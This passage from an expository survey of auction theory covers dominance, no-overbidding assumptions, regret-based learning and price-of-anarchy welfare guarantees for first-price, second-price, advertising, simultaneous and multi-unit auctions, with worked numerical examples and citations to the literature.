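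Robles and Shimoji (2012), in *On Rationalizability and Beliefs in Discrete Private-Value First-Price Auctions*, give different conditions under which each value has a single rationalizable bid. When values are independent, their conditions are weaker than Dekel and Wolinsky's. They require many bidders only if some value has a low reverse hazard rate (the probability that a bidder has exactly that value, given that its value is no higher), because low bids are unattractive only if bidders have to worry about rivals with the same value. The result also covers risk-averse bidders and bidders whose values come from different distributions.

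### Why the grid reverses the verdict

A finite grid has a lowest surviving bid. Anyone who makes that bid risks a tie, which they can avoid by bidding slightly more. With continuous bids, rivals could always be bidding even lower, so low bids can always be justified.

The grid must be finite, not just discrete. Dekel and Wolinsky show this with an auction that allows only the bids 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These bids have gaps between them, but there is no smallest bid. A bidder can justify bidding 1/10 by believing that rivals who can afford it will bid 1/11, and can justify 1/11 in the same way. Small bids therefore survive however many bidders there are.

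The two results are compatible because they describe different situations. Battigalli and Siniscalchi consider their continuous model an acceptable approximation when bid increments are small and there are not very many bidders, and that seems right for an auction where five bidders bid in whole cents. Dekel and Wolinsky's result applies when the increment stays fixed while the number of bidders grows.

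The large-auction result also requires bidders to reason through many steps. The proof uses about twice as many rounds as there are possible bids, so an auction in cents up to $1 takes about 200 layers of bidders knowing what others know. If bidders also avoid weakly dominated bids, two rounds are enough to show that the winning bid is almost certainly one increment below the highest possible value. This conclusion is weaker but more believable. Some learning rules may also discard bids without such reasoning, and *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) analyzes learning bidders through a related kind of repeated removal.

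### When the order of removal matters

Weak dominance makes the argument much shorter, but removing weakly dominated bids in every round can make the result depend on the order of removal. A bid is weakly dominated only if it does strictly worse than some alternative against at least one rival bid. If that rival bid has already been removed, the bid and its alternative may do equally well, and then neither can be removed.

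Consider a second-price auction in which Alice has value 1 and Bob has value 2. If we remove Bob's dominated bids first, he bids 2. Alice then loses with any bid below 2, so all those bids are equally good for her and the price could be anything from 0 to 2. If we remove Alice's dominated bids first, she bids 1 and Bob may bid anything above 1, so the price is always 1. Similarly, in *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (2011), removing every player's weakly dominated strategies in each round leads to the intended outcome, but removing only the higher-value players' first apparently does not.

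Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2011), in *Sequential Auctions and Externalities*, require a bid to survive every possible order of elimination, which avoids having to choose one. This requirement can eliminate sensible equilibria. In a first-price auction with the same values and continuous bids, Alice's surviving bids are those below 1 and Bob's are those up to and including 1. In the natural equilibrium, both bid 1 and Bob wins the tie, but this equilibrium is eliminated because Alice's bid equals her value. Paes Leme and colleagues therefore take the closure of the surviving set, which adds any bid that surviving bids come arbitrarily close to, including Alice's bid of 1.

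They use this definition for auctions with externalities, where losers care who wins. A sports team, for example, might pay more to keep a player from one rival than from another. Suppose that three buyers would pay at most these amounts to win instead of a particular rival:

| | Instead of buyer 1 | Instead of buyer 2 | Instead of buyer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Buyer 2 | 4 | – | 3 |
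| Buyer 3 | 6 | 5 | – |

We can find the surviving bids in a first-price auction by imagining a price that rises from zero. A buyer drops out once it would not pay the current price to beat anyone still in. Buyer 1 drops out at 2 and buyer 2 at 3, so buyer 3 wins at 3. Each buyer's surviving bids run from 0 up to the price at which it drops out, and taking the closure adds that price to the set. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium always lies within these closed sets.

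In a second-price auction with the same three buyers, the surviving set can be empty. Narayan, Prebet and Vetta (2019), in *The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions*, show this by comparing two orders:

- Remove buyer 3's bids between 1 and 2, all of which a bid of 5 weakly dominates. Any bid in that range must now come from buyer 2, and buyer 1 would pay only 1 to beat buyer 2. So 1 weakly dominates all of buyer 1's other bids.
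- Remove buyer 2's bids between 1 and 2 instead. Any bid in that range must now come from buyer 3, and buyer 1 would pay 2 to beat buyer 3. So 2 weakly dominates all of buyer 1's other bids.

No bid by buyer 1 survives both orders. Taking the closure doesn't help, because the closure of an empty set is empty. Narayan and colleagues instead allow a bid to be removed only if a lower bid dominates it. For every losing buyer, the surviving bids then run from 0 to the drop-out price, as in the first-price auction.

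### Auctions that repeated removal solves

Repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies sometimes leaves only the efficient equilibrium. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, study when this happens in generalized Vickrey auctions, which extend the second-price auction to bidders whose values depend on one another's information. These auctions have an efficient equilibrium but usually many inefficient ones too. Chung and Ely count a strategy as dominated only if another strategy is at least as good for every possible combination of signals, so bidders need no beliefs about how likely those signals are.

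Suppose that two bidders have signals between 0 and 1, and that each values the item at its own signal plus half of the other's. In the efficient equilibrium of a second-price auction, each bids 1.5 times its own signal, so a bid of 0.75 comes from a bidder with a signal of 0.5.

1. A bidder with signal s knows only that its value is between s and s + 0.5. Bids outside that range are dominated, so only bidders with signals from 0.25 to 0.75 might bid 0.75.
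2. Winning at a price of 0.75 now shows that the rival's signal is in that range, so the item is worth between s + 0.125 and s + 0.375. This leaves only signals from 0.375 to 0.625.
3. The same reasoning narrows the range to between 0.4375 and 0.5625, and it halves again in every further round.

In the limit, only a bidder with signal 0.5 bids 0.75, as in the efficient equilibrium. Chung and Ely prove that this works for any two bidders who satisfy a single-crossing condition, roughly that a bidder's signal affects its own value more than it affects the other's. Auctions that rely on equilibrium need essentially the same condition to be efficient, so with two bidders the stronger guarantee requires almost no additional assumptions.

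The order of removal could still matter, because there are infinitely many strategies. A procedure might put off removing a dominated strategy forever, and so never remove others that become dominated only once it is gone. Chung and Ely rule this out by requiring that a strategy be removed once it has been dominated for some fixed number of consecutive rounds. They also require that a surviving strategy dominate each one removed. Every order that meets these requirements leads to an efficient outcome.

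With three or more bidders, single crossing is no longer enough. In the symmetric linear case, a bidder's own signal must affect its value more than all the rivals' signals combined. If each rival's signal counts for 0.4 as much as the bidder's own, repeated removal works with three bidders but fails with four, because the three rivals' signals together count for 1.2. Chung and Ely show that the revelation principle fails here too, so an auction in which bidders do something other than report their signals might succeed even when this condition is not met.

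## Keeping equilibrium but ruling out bids above value

Avoiding dominated bids guarantees nothing in a first-price auction, and removing them repeatedly helps only in special cases. Algorithmic work on auctions therefore usually still assumes some form of equilibrium and rules out only the bids that create absurd equilibria, such as Dan's winning bid of 10 for an item worth 0.5. This assumption of no overbidding matters most in second-price and similar auctions, where a very high bid may cost the bidder nothing.

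### Advertising slots

Search engines have long sold advertising space through generalized second-price auctions. Each advertiser bids an amount per click. The search engine multiplies the bid by a quality factor, which estimates how likely users are to click on that ad, and ranks the ads by the result. Higher-ranked ads get better slots. Each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. If all quality factors are equal, this is the next-highest bid.

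Truthful bidding is not dominant here. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks a day and the second slot brings 80. An advertiser values a click at $10, and its rivals bid $8 and $1. If the advertiser bids $10, it wins the top slot and earns 100 × (10 − 8) = $200. If it bids $5, it wins the second slot and earns 80 × (10 − 1) = $720.

Bidding above value, however, is weakly dominated, as it is in an ordinary second-price auction. If quality factors are equal, overbidding changes the result only when the next bid down is also above value, and the advertiser then loses money on every click. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore assume that nobody bids above value. They need some such assumption because the ordinary second-price auction is the special case with one slot.

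They prove that welfare is then at least:

- 78% of the maximum in pure Nash equilibria, when advertisers know each other's values
- 43% in mixed Nash and coarse correlated equilibria with fixed values, and so also when advertisers have no regret
- 34% in Bayes-Nash equilibria, when values and quality factors are uncertain

The first figure is nearly exact, since an example with three advertisers reaches only 79%. None of the figures depends on the number of advertisers. The third holds even if values and quality factors are correlated and some advertisers know more than others.

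A simpler argument guarantees only one quarter, but it shows how the assumption is used. Take a Nash equilibrium and let each advertiser consider bidding half its value. This bid might win a slot at least as good as the one the advertiser would have in the efficient allocation. If so, the advertiser earns at least half of what it contributes to maximum welfare. If not, whoever now holds that slot must be bidding at least half the advertiser's value. Adding up over all advertisers gives

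total utility + total of (clicks × winning bid) ≥ ½ × maximum welfare.

Total utility is at most welfare. The second term is also at most welfare, but only because nobody bids above value. Twice the welfare is therefore at least half the maximum. The argument requires only that no advertiser would gain by always bidding half its value, so it also works for advertisers with no regret.

### Several second-price auctions at once

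Someone who bids on several eBay listings at the same time is taking part in something close to simultaneous second-price auctions. Each item has its own auction, and bidders submit all their bids at once. They can't make one bid conditional on losing another, even though an item's value to them may depend on what else they win. Researchers usually distinguish three classes of values, each of which includes the one before:

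- With submodular values, an item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. A unit-demand bidder, who has a use for only the best item in its bundle, is an example.
- With XOS values, the bidder has several lists of item values, and a bundle is worth the highest total that any one list gives it.
- With subadditive values, two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.

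No overbidding has two versions in this setting. Strong no overbidding requires that, for every bundle S, the bidder's bids on the items in S add up to no more than v(S). The bidder then can't lose money, whatever its rivals do. Weak no overbidding concerns only the bundle W that the bidder wins, given how rivals actually bid, and need hold only on average:

E[b(W)] ≤ E[v(W)],

where b(W) is the total of the bidder's bids on W.

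*Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* gives an example of the difference between weak and strong no overbidding. A unit-demand bidder has value 1 for either of two items. A rival values one item at 0.9 and the other at 1.1, with each item equally likely to be the one it values at 0.9, and bids truthfully. The unit-demand bidder's best reply is to bid, say, 0.95 on both items. It then always wins exactly one item, pays 0.9 and earns 0.1. Weak no overbidding allows this, but strong no overbidding does not, because the two bids add up to 1.9 for a pair worth 1. Under the strong version, the bidder can bid above 0.9 on only one item, so its expected profit falls to 0.05.

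Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira began this line of research in 2008 by proving that with XOS values and strong no overbidding, every pure or Bayes-Nash equilibrium has at least half the maximum welfare. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011), in *Welfare Guarantees for Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, extended the guarantee of one half to subadditive values, but only for pure equilibria, which may not exist. They showed that Bayes-Nash equilibria with subadditive values can have less than half the maximum welfare, and their guarantee for these equilibria was roughly 1/(2 ln m), which shrinks as the number of items m grows. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* replaced this with one quarter, under either version of no overbidding.

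| Values | Pure equilibria | Bayes-Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| XOS | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | at least 1/4, at most 0.485 |
| Unrestricted | 1/2 | can fall in proportion to 1/√m |

The last row comes from the later version of the same paper, *Simultaneous Auctions without Complements are (almost) Efficient*, by Feldman, Fu and colleagues. That version credits the result for pure equilibria to Fu, Kleinberg and Lavi, and also extends the guarantee of one quarter to coarse correlated equilibria.

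The proof for subadditive values rests on a neat trick. Consider the bundle O that a bidder would receive in the efficient allocation. The highest rival bids on those items act as random prices. Let the bidder draw its own bids from the same distribution as these prices, independently. For any two draws, the items that the first wins against the second and those that the second wins against the first together make up O. By subadditivity, the two winning bundles are worth at least v(O) in total, and by symmetry each is worth the same on average. The bidder therefore wins at least v(O)/2 on average and pays at most the expected total of the prices. (For second-price auctions the proof also trims the bids so that they respect no overbidding.) In equilibrium this deviation can't be profitable, and adding up over all bidders gives

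total utility ≥ ½ × maximum welfare − total of the winning bids,

with every term an expectation. No overbidding keeps the total of the winning bids below welfare, which leads to one quarter as before. In first-price auctions, total utility already equals welfare minus the winning bids. The two bid terms cancel, and the guarantee is one half without any assumption about overbidding.

This guarantee requires the values to be independent. If they are correlated, the guaranteed fraction can shrink towards zero as the number of bidders grows, unlike in the advertising auction.

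The guarantee of one half for pure equilibria can't be improved without further assumptions. In an example from Bhawalkar and Roughgarden, one bidder values item A at 1, item B at 2 and the pair at 2. The other values A at 2, B at 1 and the pair at 2. If each bids 1 on the item it likes less and 0 on the other, each wins the item it likes less for free. Welfare is 2 instead of the optimal 4, but neither bidder benefits from switching, because it would pay 1 for an item worth only 1 more to it.

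Feldman and Shabtai (2020), in *Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding*, rule out this kind of equilibrium by also assuming that bidders never bid less than the value an item would add to what they have. Here the first bidder would have to bid at least 1 on B. With both assumptions, the guarantee for XOS values rises to two thirds. Feldman and Shabtai motivate the second assumption with empirical studies of second-price formats.

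### Undominated bids with 2% of the maximum welfare

In the advertising auction, bidders who avoid dominated bids never overbid. The same is not true in simultaneous auctions, as a counterexample in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* shows.

There are n items and n unit-demand bidders. Each of bidders 1 to n − 1 values two items, the one with its own number and item n, at 1 − ε each, where ε is small. Bidder n values each of items 1 to n − 1 at 1 and has no use for item n. They bid as follows:

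- Bidder n bids 1 on every one of the first n − 1 items.
- Every other bidder bids 0 on its own item and 1 − ε on item n.

Bidder n wins n − 1 items for nothing, although it can use only one of them. One of the others wins item n. Welfare is therefore 1 + (1 − ε) = 2 − ε. In the efficient allocation, bidder n takes item 1, bidder 1 takes item n and everyone else takes their own item, so welfare is 1 + (n − 1)(1 − ε), or nearly n. With 100 bidders and ε = 0.01, welfare in the equilibrium is 1.99, about 2% of the efficient 99.01.

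No bidder can gain by changing its bids. Bidder n already gets a value of 1 for free. Any other bidder would have to pay 1 for its own item, which is worth slightly less than 1 to it. With three or more bidders, competition for item n also removes any profit from winning that item.

The bids are also undominated, because every alternative is worse against some rival bids. Suppose bidder n lowered one of its bids, say to 0.8 on item 5. If rivals bid 0.9 on item 5 and far more on everything else, the original bids would win item 5 at a profit of 0.1 and the new ones would win nothing. If bidder n instead raised a bid above 1, or bid on item n, it could win that item alone at a loss. The same reasoning applies to the other bidders. Each bids 0 on its own item because it might otherwise pay for a second item it can't use.

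Bidder n's bids are still reckless. With ten bidders, if its nine rivals each bid 0.9 on their own items, bidder n would pay 8.1 for a bundle worth 1. Both versions of no overbidding exclude these bids, because they add up to 9. But the bids are not dominated, because no single alternative is safer in this situation and at least as good in all others. Lowering them protects bidder n from winning many items at high prices, but it also means losing item 5 when that is the only affordable one. Bidder n will prefer lower bids only if it worries more about overpaying for many items than about missing the one it could afford. No overbidding is therefore an assumption about bidders' attitudes to risk, or their beliefs, as well as their rationality.

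Selling the items one after another creates a different problem, which ruling out dominated bids doesn't solve either. *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis, 2013) describes two first-price auctions for identical items. A wholesaler values each item at 9, and a retail buyer wants only one, at 5. If the wholesaler wins both, it pays 5 each time and earns 8. If it lets the retail buyer win the first item, it faces no competition for the second and earns 9. Welfare is then 14 instead of 18. With more items and bidders, the fraction of optimal welfare achieved can fall in proportion to 1/min(n, m), even in equilibria that survive repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies.

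### Identical units

Dominance is more powerful when the items are identical. In a uniform-price auction of k units, each bidder submits a list of bids, one for each additional unit, and no bid may exceed the one before it. The k highest bids win, and every unit sells at the highest losing bid. The US Treasury has sold notes through a version of this auction since 1992. *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (Markakis and Telelis, 2012) studies it for bidders with submodular values, who value each additional unit no more than the one before.

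In this auction, bidding more for a unit than that unit adds in value is weakly dominated. A bidder who values a first unit at 1 and a second at 0.4 should not bid 0.7 for each, although strong no overbidding would allow it because the bids and the values both total 1.4. Avoiding dominated bids therefore rules out more here than no overbidding does, whereas in simultaneous auctions it rules out less. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) uses a similar result to narrow the range of bids a learning algorithm has to consider.

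An undominated bid for the first unit must equal its value. This bid can set the price only if the bidder wins nothing, so lowering it never saves money and may lose a profitable unit. Bids for later units can set the price the bidder pays for earlier ones, so the bidder has a reason to lower them, a practice economists call demand reduction.

Suppose there are two units, and one bidder values each at 1 while the other wants only one and values it at 0.6. If both bid truthfully, the first bidder wins both units at 0.6 each and earns 0.8. If the first bidder instead bids 1 and 0, it wins one unit for free and earns 1. This is the only pure equilibrium in undominated bids, and its welfare is 1.6 out of a possible 2. There is also an efficient equilibrium where the second bidder bids 0, but that bid is dominated. Ruling out dominated bids can therefore remove good equilibria along with bad ones.

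The loss is limited because every bidder who should win something bids truthfully for its first unit and so wins at least one. Markakis and Telelis prove that pure equilibria in undominated bids achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of maximum welfare, and that this bound is almost exact when the number of units, k, is large. The exact worst cases are 75% for two units, 72% for three and 73% for four. For Bayes-Nash equilibria in undominated bids, the guarantee is 1/(4 − 2/k), which is one third for two units and approaches one quarter as k grows. Under the ordinary no-overbidding assumption, the guarantee is one quarter for any number of units.

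### Changing the rules so that overbidding is dominated

A designer who doubts that bidders will avoid overbidding can sometimes change the auction. In *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions*, Lucier and Borodin (2018) study combinatorial auctions that use greedy algorithms. The auctioneer considers bids in order of priority, such as highest to lowest, and accepts each one compatible with those already accepted. Winners pay their critical price, the lowest bid that would have won them the same bundle. If the algorithm secures 1/c of maximum welfare when bids are honest, then every Bayes-Nash equilibrium without overbidding secures at least 1/(c + 1).

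Overbidding can be strictly profitable in these auctions. Suppose there are three items, a, b and c, and each bidder can win only one. Bidder 1 values b at 2 and c at 4. Bidder 2 bids 3 on c. Bidder 3 bids either 1 on a or 6 on b, with equal probability. If bidder 1 bids truthfully, it always wins c at a price of 3 and earns 1. If it instead bids 5 on b and 4 on c, it wins b for free when bidder 3 bids on a and wins c at 3 otherwise, so its expected profit is 1.5. The overbid helps because it makes the auctioneer try bidder 1's bid on b before its bid on c.

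Lucier and Borodin fix this by keeping only each bidder's highest bid before running the algorithm. Winners still pay critical prices. For a bidder who has settled on one bundle, the auction works like a second-price auction, so by Vickrey's argument, any bid other than the bundle's true value is dominated. The guarantee of 1/(c + 1) then requires only that bidders play an equilibrium in undominated bids.

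The disadvantage is that bidders can no longer name a second choice. Bidder 1 has to choose between b and c, and earns 1 on average either way against the same rival bids.

### When the assumption excludes best replies

Caragiannis and colleagues defend the no-overbidding assumption because an advertiser who bids above value risks a loss without any possible benefit. This argument is convincing for advertising slots, where such a bid is dominated, but less so for simultaneous auctions, where even the weak version of the assumption can rule out profitable bids.

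The figure of 0.485 in the table comes from an example with two bidders and two groups of three items. For bidder 1, the values of items in the first group add up. One item, chosen at random, is worth 0.85 and the other two are worth 0.06 each. Bidder 1 values the second group at 2 if it gets all three items and at 1 if it gets one or two. If it wins items from both groups, it benefits only from the more valuable set. Bidder 2 has the same values with the groups swapped. Suppose each bidder bids its item values in the group where they add up and 0 in the other group. Each then wins a group worth 0.97 to it for free, so welfare is 1.94, whereas it would be 4 if they swapped groups.

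Bidder 1 could win the other group by bidding 0.85 on all three items. It would pay 0.97 for a bundle worth 2 and earn 1.03. But these bids add up to 2.55, so weak no overbidding forbids them, along with the only other profitable deviation. The inefficient bids count as an equilibrium only because of this ban. If bidder 1 is right about how bidder 2 bids, overbidding carries no risk.

In pay-as-bid auctions too, it matters whether the ban applies to the bid on each unit or only to the total bid. *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2026) considers bidders who count each dollar they pay as less than a dollar. Suppose such a bidder gives payments half weight and ten units are on sale. The first is worth 1 to it and each of the others very slightly less, and all rival bids lie between these two values. If the bidder may not bid above its value for any unit, it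 can win only one, for a utility of about 0.5. If only its total bid must not exceed its total value, it can bid slightly more than its rivals on all ten units and win them all, for a utility of about 5.

One response is to keep overbids in the game but consider only equilibria in which nobody overbids. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) distinguishes this from removing overbids from the game. Bidders must have no profitable deviation, even to an overbid, so the assumption can't create artificial equilibria. Every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the game without overbids, so guarantees proved for that restricted game still apply. But there may be no such equilibrium. In the example with values of 0.9 and 1.1, no bid that satisfies strong no overbidding is a best reply to a truthful rival.

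The guarantees also hold in weaker form when bidders bid somewhat above value. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden show that if bidders' total bids on a bundle can be up to γ times its value, pure equilibria with subadditive values still achieve at least 1/(γ + 1) of maximum welfare. Allowing bids of up to twice the value reduces the guarantee from one half to one third. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* left open whether some weaker restriction could guarantee a constant fraction of welfare without ever excluding a best reply.

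## Assuming only low regret: welfare bounds and computational limits

Some proofs in the previous section, such as the simple argument for advertising slots, work for bidders with low regret as well as for bidders in equilibrium. A bidder can have low regret without predicting what anyone else will do. Perhaps, then, low regret is all we need to assume about bidders.

### The price of total anarchy

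Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) proposed this for games in general in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*. They doubted that players could compute a Nash equilibrium or settle on the same one. They also pointed out that a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it randomizes over, so it has no immediate reason to use the equilibrium probabilities. Low regret is a weaker assumption, and in a large game a player with high regret can usually do better by switching to a low-regret algorithm.

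The price of total anarchy is the price of anarchy with low-regret play in place of Nash equilibrium. Players in a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so the guarantee for low-regret play can't be better than the one for Nash equilibria. Blum and colleagues showed that it is often just as good. In "valid games", a class that includes some multi-item auctions, both guarantees are half the optimal welfare. But when players choose among n parallel links and the social cost is the load on the busiest link, low-regret play can make that load larger than the optimum by a factor that grows at least as fast as √n. This is exponentially worse than in Nash equilibria.

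### The half-of-value proof

A short proof gives a welfare guarantee of one half for first-price auctions. Roughgarden and colleagues present it for Bayes-Nash equilibria, but it works equally well for learning bidders. Suppose that n bidders with fixed values repeat the auction for T rounds, and that no bidder's regret per round exceeds ε. Let v be the highest value, pₜ the highest bid in round t, and P the average of pₜ over all rounds.

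1. If the bidder with value v had bid v/2 in round t, it would have earned at least v/2 − pₜ. A winning bid of v/2 earns v/2. A losing one earns 0, but then some rival bid at least v/2, so v/2 − pₜ is at most 0.
2. Averaging over the rounds, a bidder who always bid v/2 would have earned at least v/2 − P per round.
3. Since its regret is at most ε, this bidder actually earned at least v/2 − P − ε per round.
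4. Every other bidder could have earned 0 by always bidding 0, so each actually earned at least −ε per round.
5. Welfare equals the bidders' utilities plus revenue, and average revenue is P. Adding everything up, P cancels:

average welfare ≥ v/2 − nε.

For two bidders and v = 1, the regret of about 0.04 given earlier for exponential weights after 10,000 rounds guarantees average welfare of at least 0.42. The guarantee approaches one half as regret vanishes.

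Assuming equilibrium would change the proof only at steps 3 and 4, where ε would be zero. No deviation is profitable in equilibrium, but these steps compare each bidder's bids with just one fixed alternative. Low regret is enough because that alternative is the same in every round.

A proof in which the alternative bid depends on rivals' bids would not carry over to low-regret bidders. In a pure equilibrium, the bidder with value v could bid slightly more than the current price p and earn almost v − p, and the same calculation with this deviation shows that welfare is maximal. But regret compares a bidder's earnings only with what a single fixed bid would have earned, and when prices change from round to round, no fixed bid is always just above the price.

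The proof assumes only that the other bidders don't lose money on average, but it does need that assumption. If the highest value is 1 and someone with value 0.01 always bids 2, nobody else can win at a profit, so nobody else has any regret, and welfare is 0.01. Blum and colleagues showed that adding players who behave arbitrarily to valid games doesn't weaken the guarantee, but they noted that this is not true of every game.

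### From one half to 63%

A random alternative bid improves the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This refinement comes from Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*. Let the bidder with value v draw its bid x from the range between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − x). Higher bids are more likely, in exact proportion to how much less they earn when they win. If the highest rival bid is q, within this range, the expected utility is

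∫ (v − x) × 1/(v − x) dx, from q to (1 − 1/e)v,

which equals (1 − 1/e)v − q. If q is above the range, the bidder earns 0, which is more than this formula gives. The rest of the proof is unchanged, with 1 − 1/e in place of one half. Low regret still suffices, because a random mixture of fixed bids can't earn more on average than the best one of them.

The random bid does better because a bid of v/2 earns nothing if a rival bids slightly more than that. For a bidder with value 1 facing a rival bid of 0.51, the random bid still earns about 0.12 on average.

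### Smooth auctions

Syrgkanis and Tardos turned the inequality behind this proof into a definition. In the version that Roughgarden and colleagues use, an auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every combination of values, each bidder i has an alternative bid dᵢ (possibly random) such that, whatever bids b the bidders actually make,

Σᵢ u(dᵢ, rᵢ) ≥ λ × maximum welfare − μ × revenue(b),

where rᵢ is the list of i's rivals' bids in b. The alternative dᵢ may depend on everybody's values but not on their bids. Roughly speaking, λ is the share of maximum welfare that bidders can secure with their alternative bids, and μ is how many times current revenue they might have to pay for it. Welfare is then at least λ/max(1, μ) of the maximum.

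The first-price auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth. An all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, is (1/2, 1)-smooth. To see why, let the bidder with the highest value v bid a uniformly random amount between 0 and v while the others bid 0. Against a highest rival bid of p, this bidder wins with probability 1 − p/v and pays v/2 on average, so it earns v/2 − p on average. The auction therefore guarantees half of maximum welfare, even though it has no pure equilibria. Syrgkanis and Tardos also cover greedy combinatorial auctions in which winners pay their bids. If the greedy algorithm secures 1/c of maximum welfare with honest bids, the auction guarantees 1/(c + 0.58), with no assumption about overbidding.

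Low regret can replace equilibrium in these proofs, but second-price auctions still need the assumption that nobody overbids. In the earlier example where Dan bids 10 and Carol bids 0, neither has any regret, however often they repeat the auction. For such auctions, a weaker version of smoothness replaces revenue with the total of the winning bids, and the guarantee is λ/(1 + μ) if nobody overbids.

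### Extension to learning and private values

An extension theorem carries a guarantee from a simple setting to a more complicated one. The one for learning bidders applies when the auction is (λ, μ)-smooth, each bidder's value stays fixed, and every bidder's regret per round goes to zero. Average welfare is then eventually at least λ/μ of the maximum (taking μ to be at least 1). The proof is the one above, with the smoothness inequality replacing steps 1 and 2.

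When values are private and independent, the theorem gives the same guarantee in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium. A bidder's alternative bid may depend on its rivals' values, which it doesn't know, so the bidder draws imaginary values for them from the known distributions and makes the alternative bid for those values. Because rivals' bids are independent of the bidder's own value, the imaginary values work as well on average as the real ones.

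This argument fails when values are correlated, unless each alternative bid depends only on the bidder's own value. Roughgarden and colleagues call this condition smoothness with private deviations. The single-item first-price auction meets it, because a bidder can choose either half their value or the random bid without knowing who values the item most. Its guarantee of 1 − 1/e therefore holds under any correlation. The all-pay proof doesn't meet the condition, because only the bidder with the highest value should make the random bid.

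Roughgarden and colleagues report a 2015 result by Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos that the guarantee for smooth auctions still holds when every bidder draws a new value each round, independently of the others.

### Composition of simultaneous auctions

The guarantee does not get worse when bidders take part in many auctions at once, even though they have far more options than in a single auction. If each auction is (λ, μ)-smooth and bidders have XOS values across auctions, then all the auctions together are also (λ, μ)-smooth, even if different sellers run them without coordinating.

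A bidder's XOS values are made up of lists of item values, and the proof uses the list that gives the value of the bundle the bidder would receive in the efficient allocation. The bidder's alternative is to bid in each auction as if that list were its true values. Because the listed values add up across items, the smoothness inequalities of the separate auctions can also be added together. A bundle is always worth at least the sum of its listed values, so the bidder's true utility is at least as high as the utility calculated from the list. For instance, a bidder who wants only one item would bid half its value on the item it would receive in the efficient allocation and nothing on the others.

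Together, these results show that simultaneous first-price auctions guarantee 63% of maximum welfare when bidders have XOS values. The guarantee holds both when values are fixed and regret vanishes, and in Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values. Proving it does not require working out what an equilibrium looks like.

Syrgkanis and Tardos prove a weaker result for auctions held one after another. If each bidder cares only about the best item it wins, the guarantee is λ/(μ + 1), or about 32% for first-price auctions. The condition on values matters, as the earlier example of a wholesaler who wanted every item showed. Learning bidders also need low swap regret, because the alternative used in the proof is to bid as before until the right item comes up, which depends on the bid being replaced.

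The theorem for simultaneous auctions fails when items are complements, like a left and a right shoe. Simultaneous first-price auctions can then have equilibria with less than 1% of maximum welfare. Roughgarden and colleagues describe a proof that no simple auction, meaning one in which the number of bids per bidder grows less than exponentially with the number of items, can guarantee a constant fraction of maximum welfare for unrestricted values. Such a guarantee would yield a method for finding a good allocation with little communication, and no such method exists.

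### Where 63% is exact

With simultaneous auctions, the worst case for Nash equilibria is already 1 − 1/e of the optimal welfare. Suppose n bidders compete for n items, and each bidder values any one item at 1 and may bid on only one. In a symmetric equilibrium, each bidder picks an item at random and then randomizes its bid. With two bidders, each bids at most x with probability x/(1 − x), for x up to 1/2. Each item receives a bid with probability 3/4, so expected welfare is 1.5 out of 2. With n bidders, that probability is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which falls toward 1 − 1/e as n grows. Roughgarden and colleagues credit *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) with showing that 1 − 1/e is also the exact worst case when bidders may bid on several items, for values slightly more general than unit demand.

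For a single item, the answer depends on the equilibrium concept and on how values are distributed. These are the exact guarantees for a first-price auction, as collected by Jin and Lu (2022), in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction*:

| | Known values | Independent private values | Correlated private values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash or Bayes-Nash | 1 | 0.865 | 0.632 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 1 | between 0.632 and 0.865 | 0.632 |
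| Coarse correlated equilibrium | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

The exact figure within the middle range was an open problem in 2022. If nobody overbids, the coarse figure rises to 81% for known values and lies between 63% and 81% for independent values.

The figure of 0.865 is 1 − 1/e². The 2017 survey by Roughgarden and colleagues listed the exact constant as an open question, and by 2022 researchers had narrowed it to between 0.743 and 0.869. Jin and Lu (2022) then proved this value in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*.

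Their worst case has one strong bidder, whose value is always 1, and a great many weak bidders who each have a negligible chance of winning. The strong bidder should always win, but it bids low in the hope of a bargain and sometimes loses. We can describe the equilibrium with a parameter t between 1 and 2:

- The highest weak value is at most 1 − t·e^(2−2t) with probability (4/t²)·e^(2t−4).
- A weak bidder with value 1 − t·e^(2−2t) bids 1 − t²·e^(2−2t).
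- The strong bidder bids no more than this with probability t²/4.

When a weak bidder wins, the welfare loss is 1 minus its value, or t·e^(2−2t). Multiplying this by the probability that the strong bidder loses, and averaging over the highest weak value, gives an expected loss of

(2/e²) × ∫ (t − 1) dt, from 1 to 2,

which equals 1/e², or 13.5%.

Welfare losses can be much smaller in ordinary asymmetric auctions. In another of Jin and Lu's examples, Alice's value is always 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 1. Alice randomizes her bid between 0.5 and 0.75. If Bob's value is 0.75, he bids 2/3 and wins 55% of the time. But Jin and Lu's formulas imply an average welfare loss of only about 4% across all of Bob's possible values.

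A smoothness proof of the kind above could not have established the constant, because it would also apply to coarse correlated equilibria, for which the 63% bound is exact. Jin and Lu instead describe each equilibrium by its bid distributions, from which they can recover the bidders' values, and then transform any instance step by step into the worst one.

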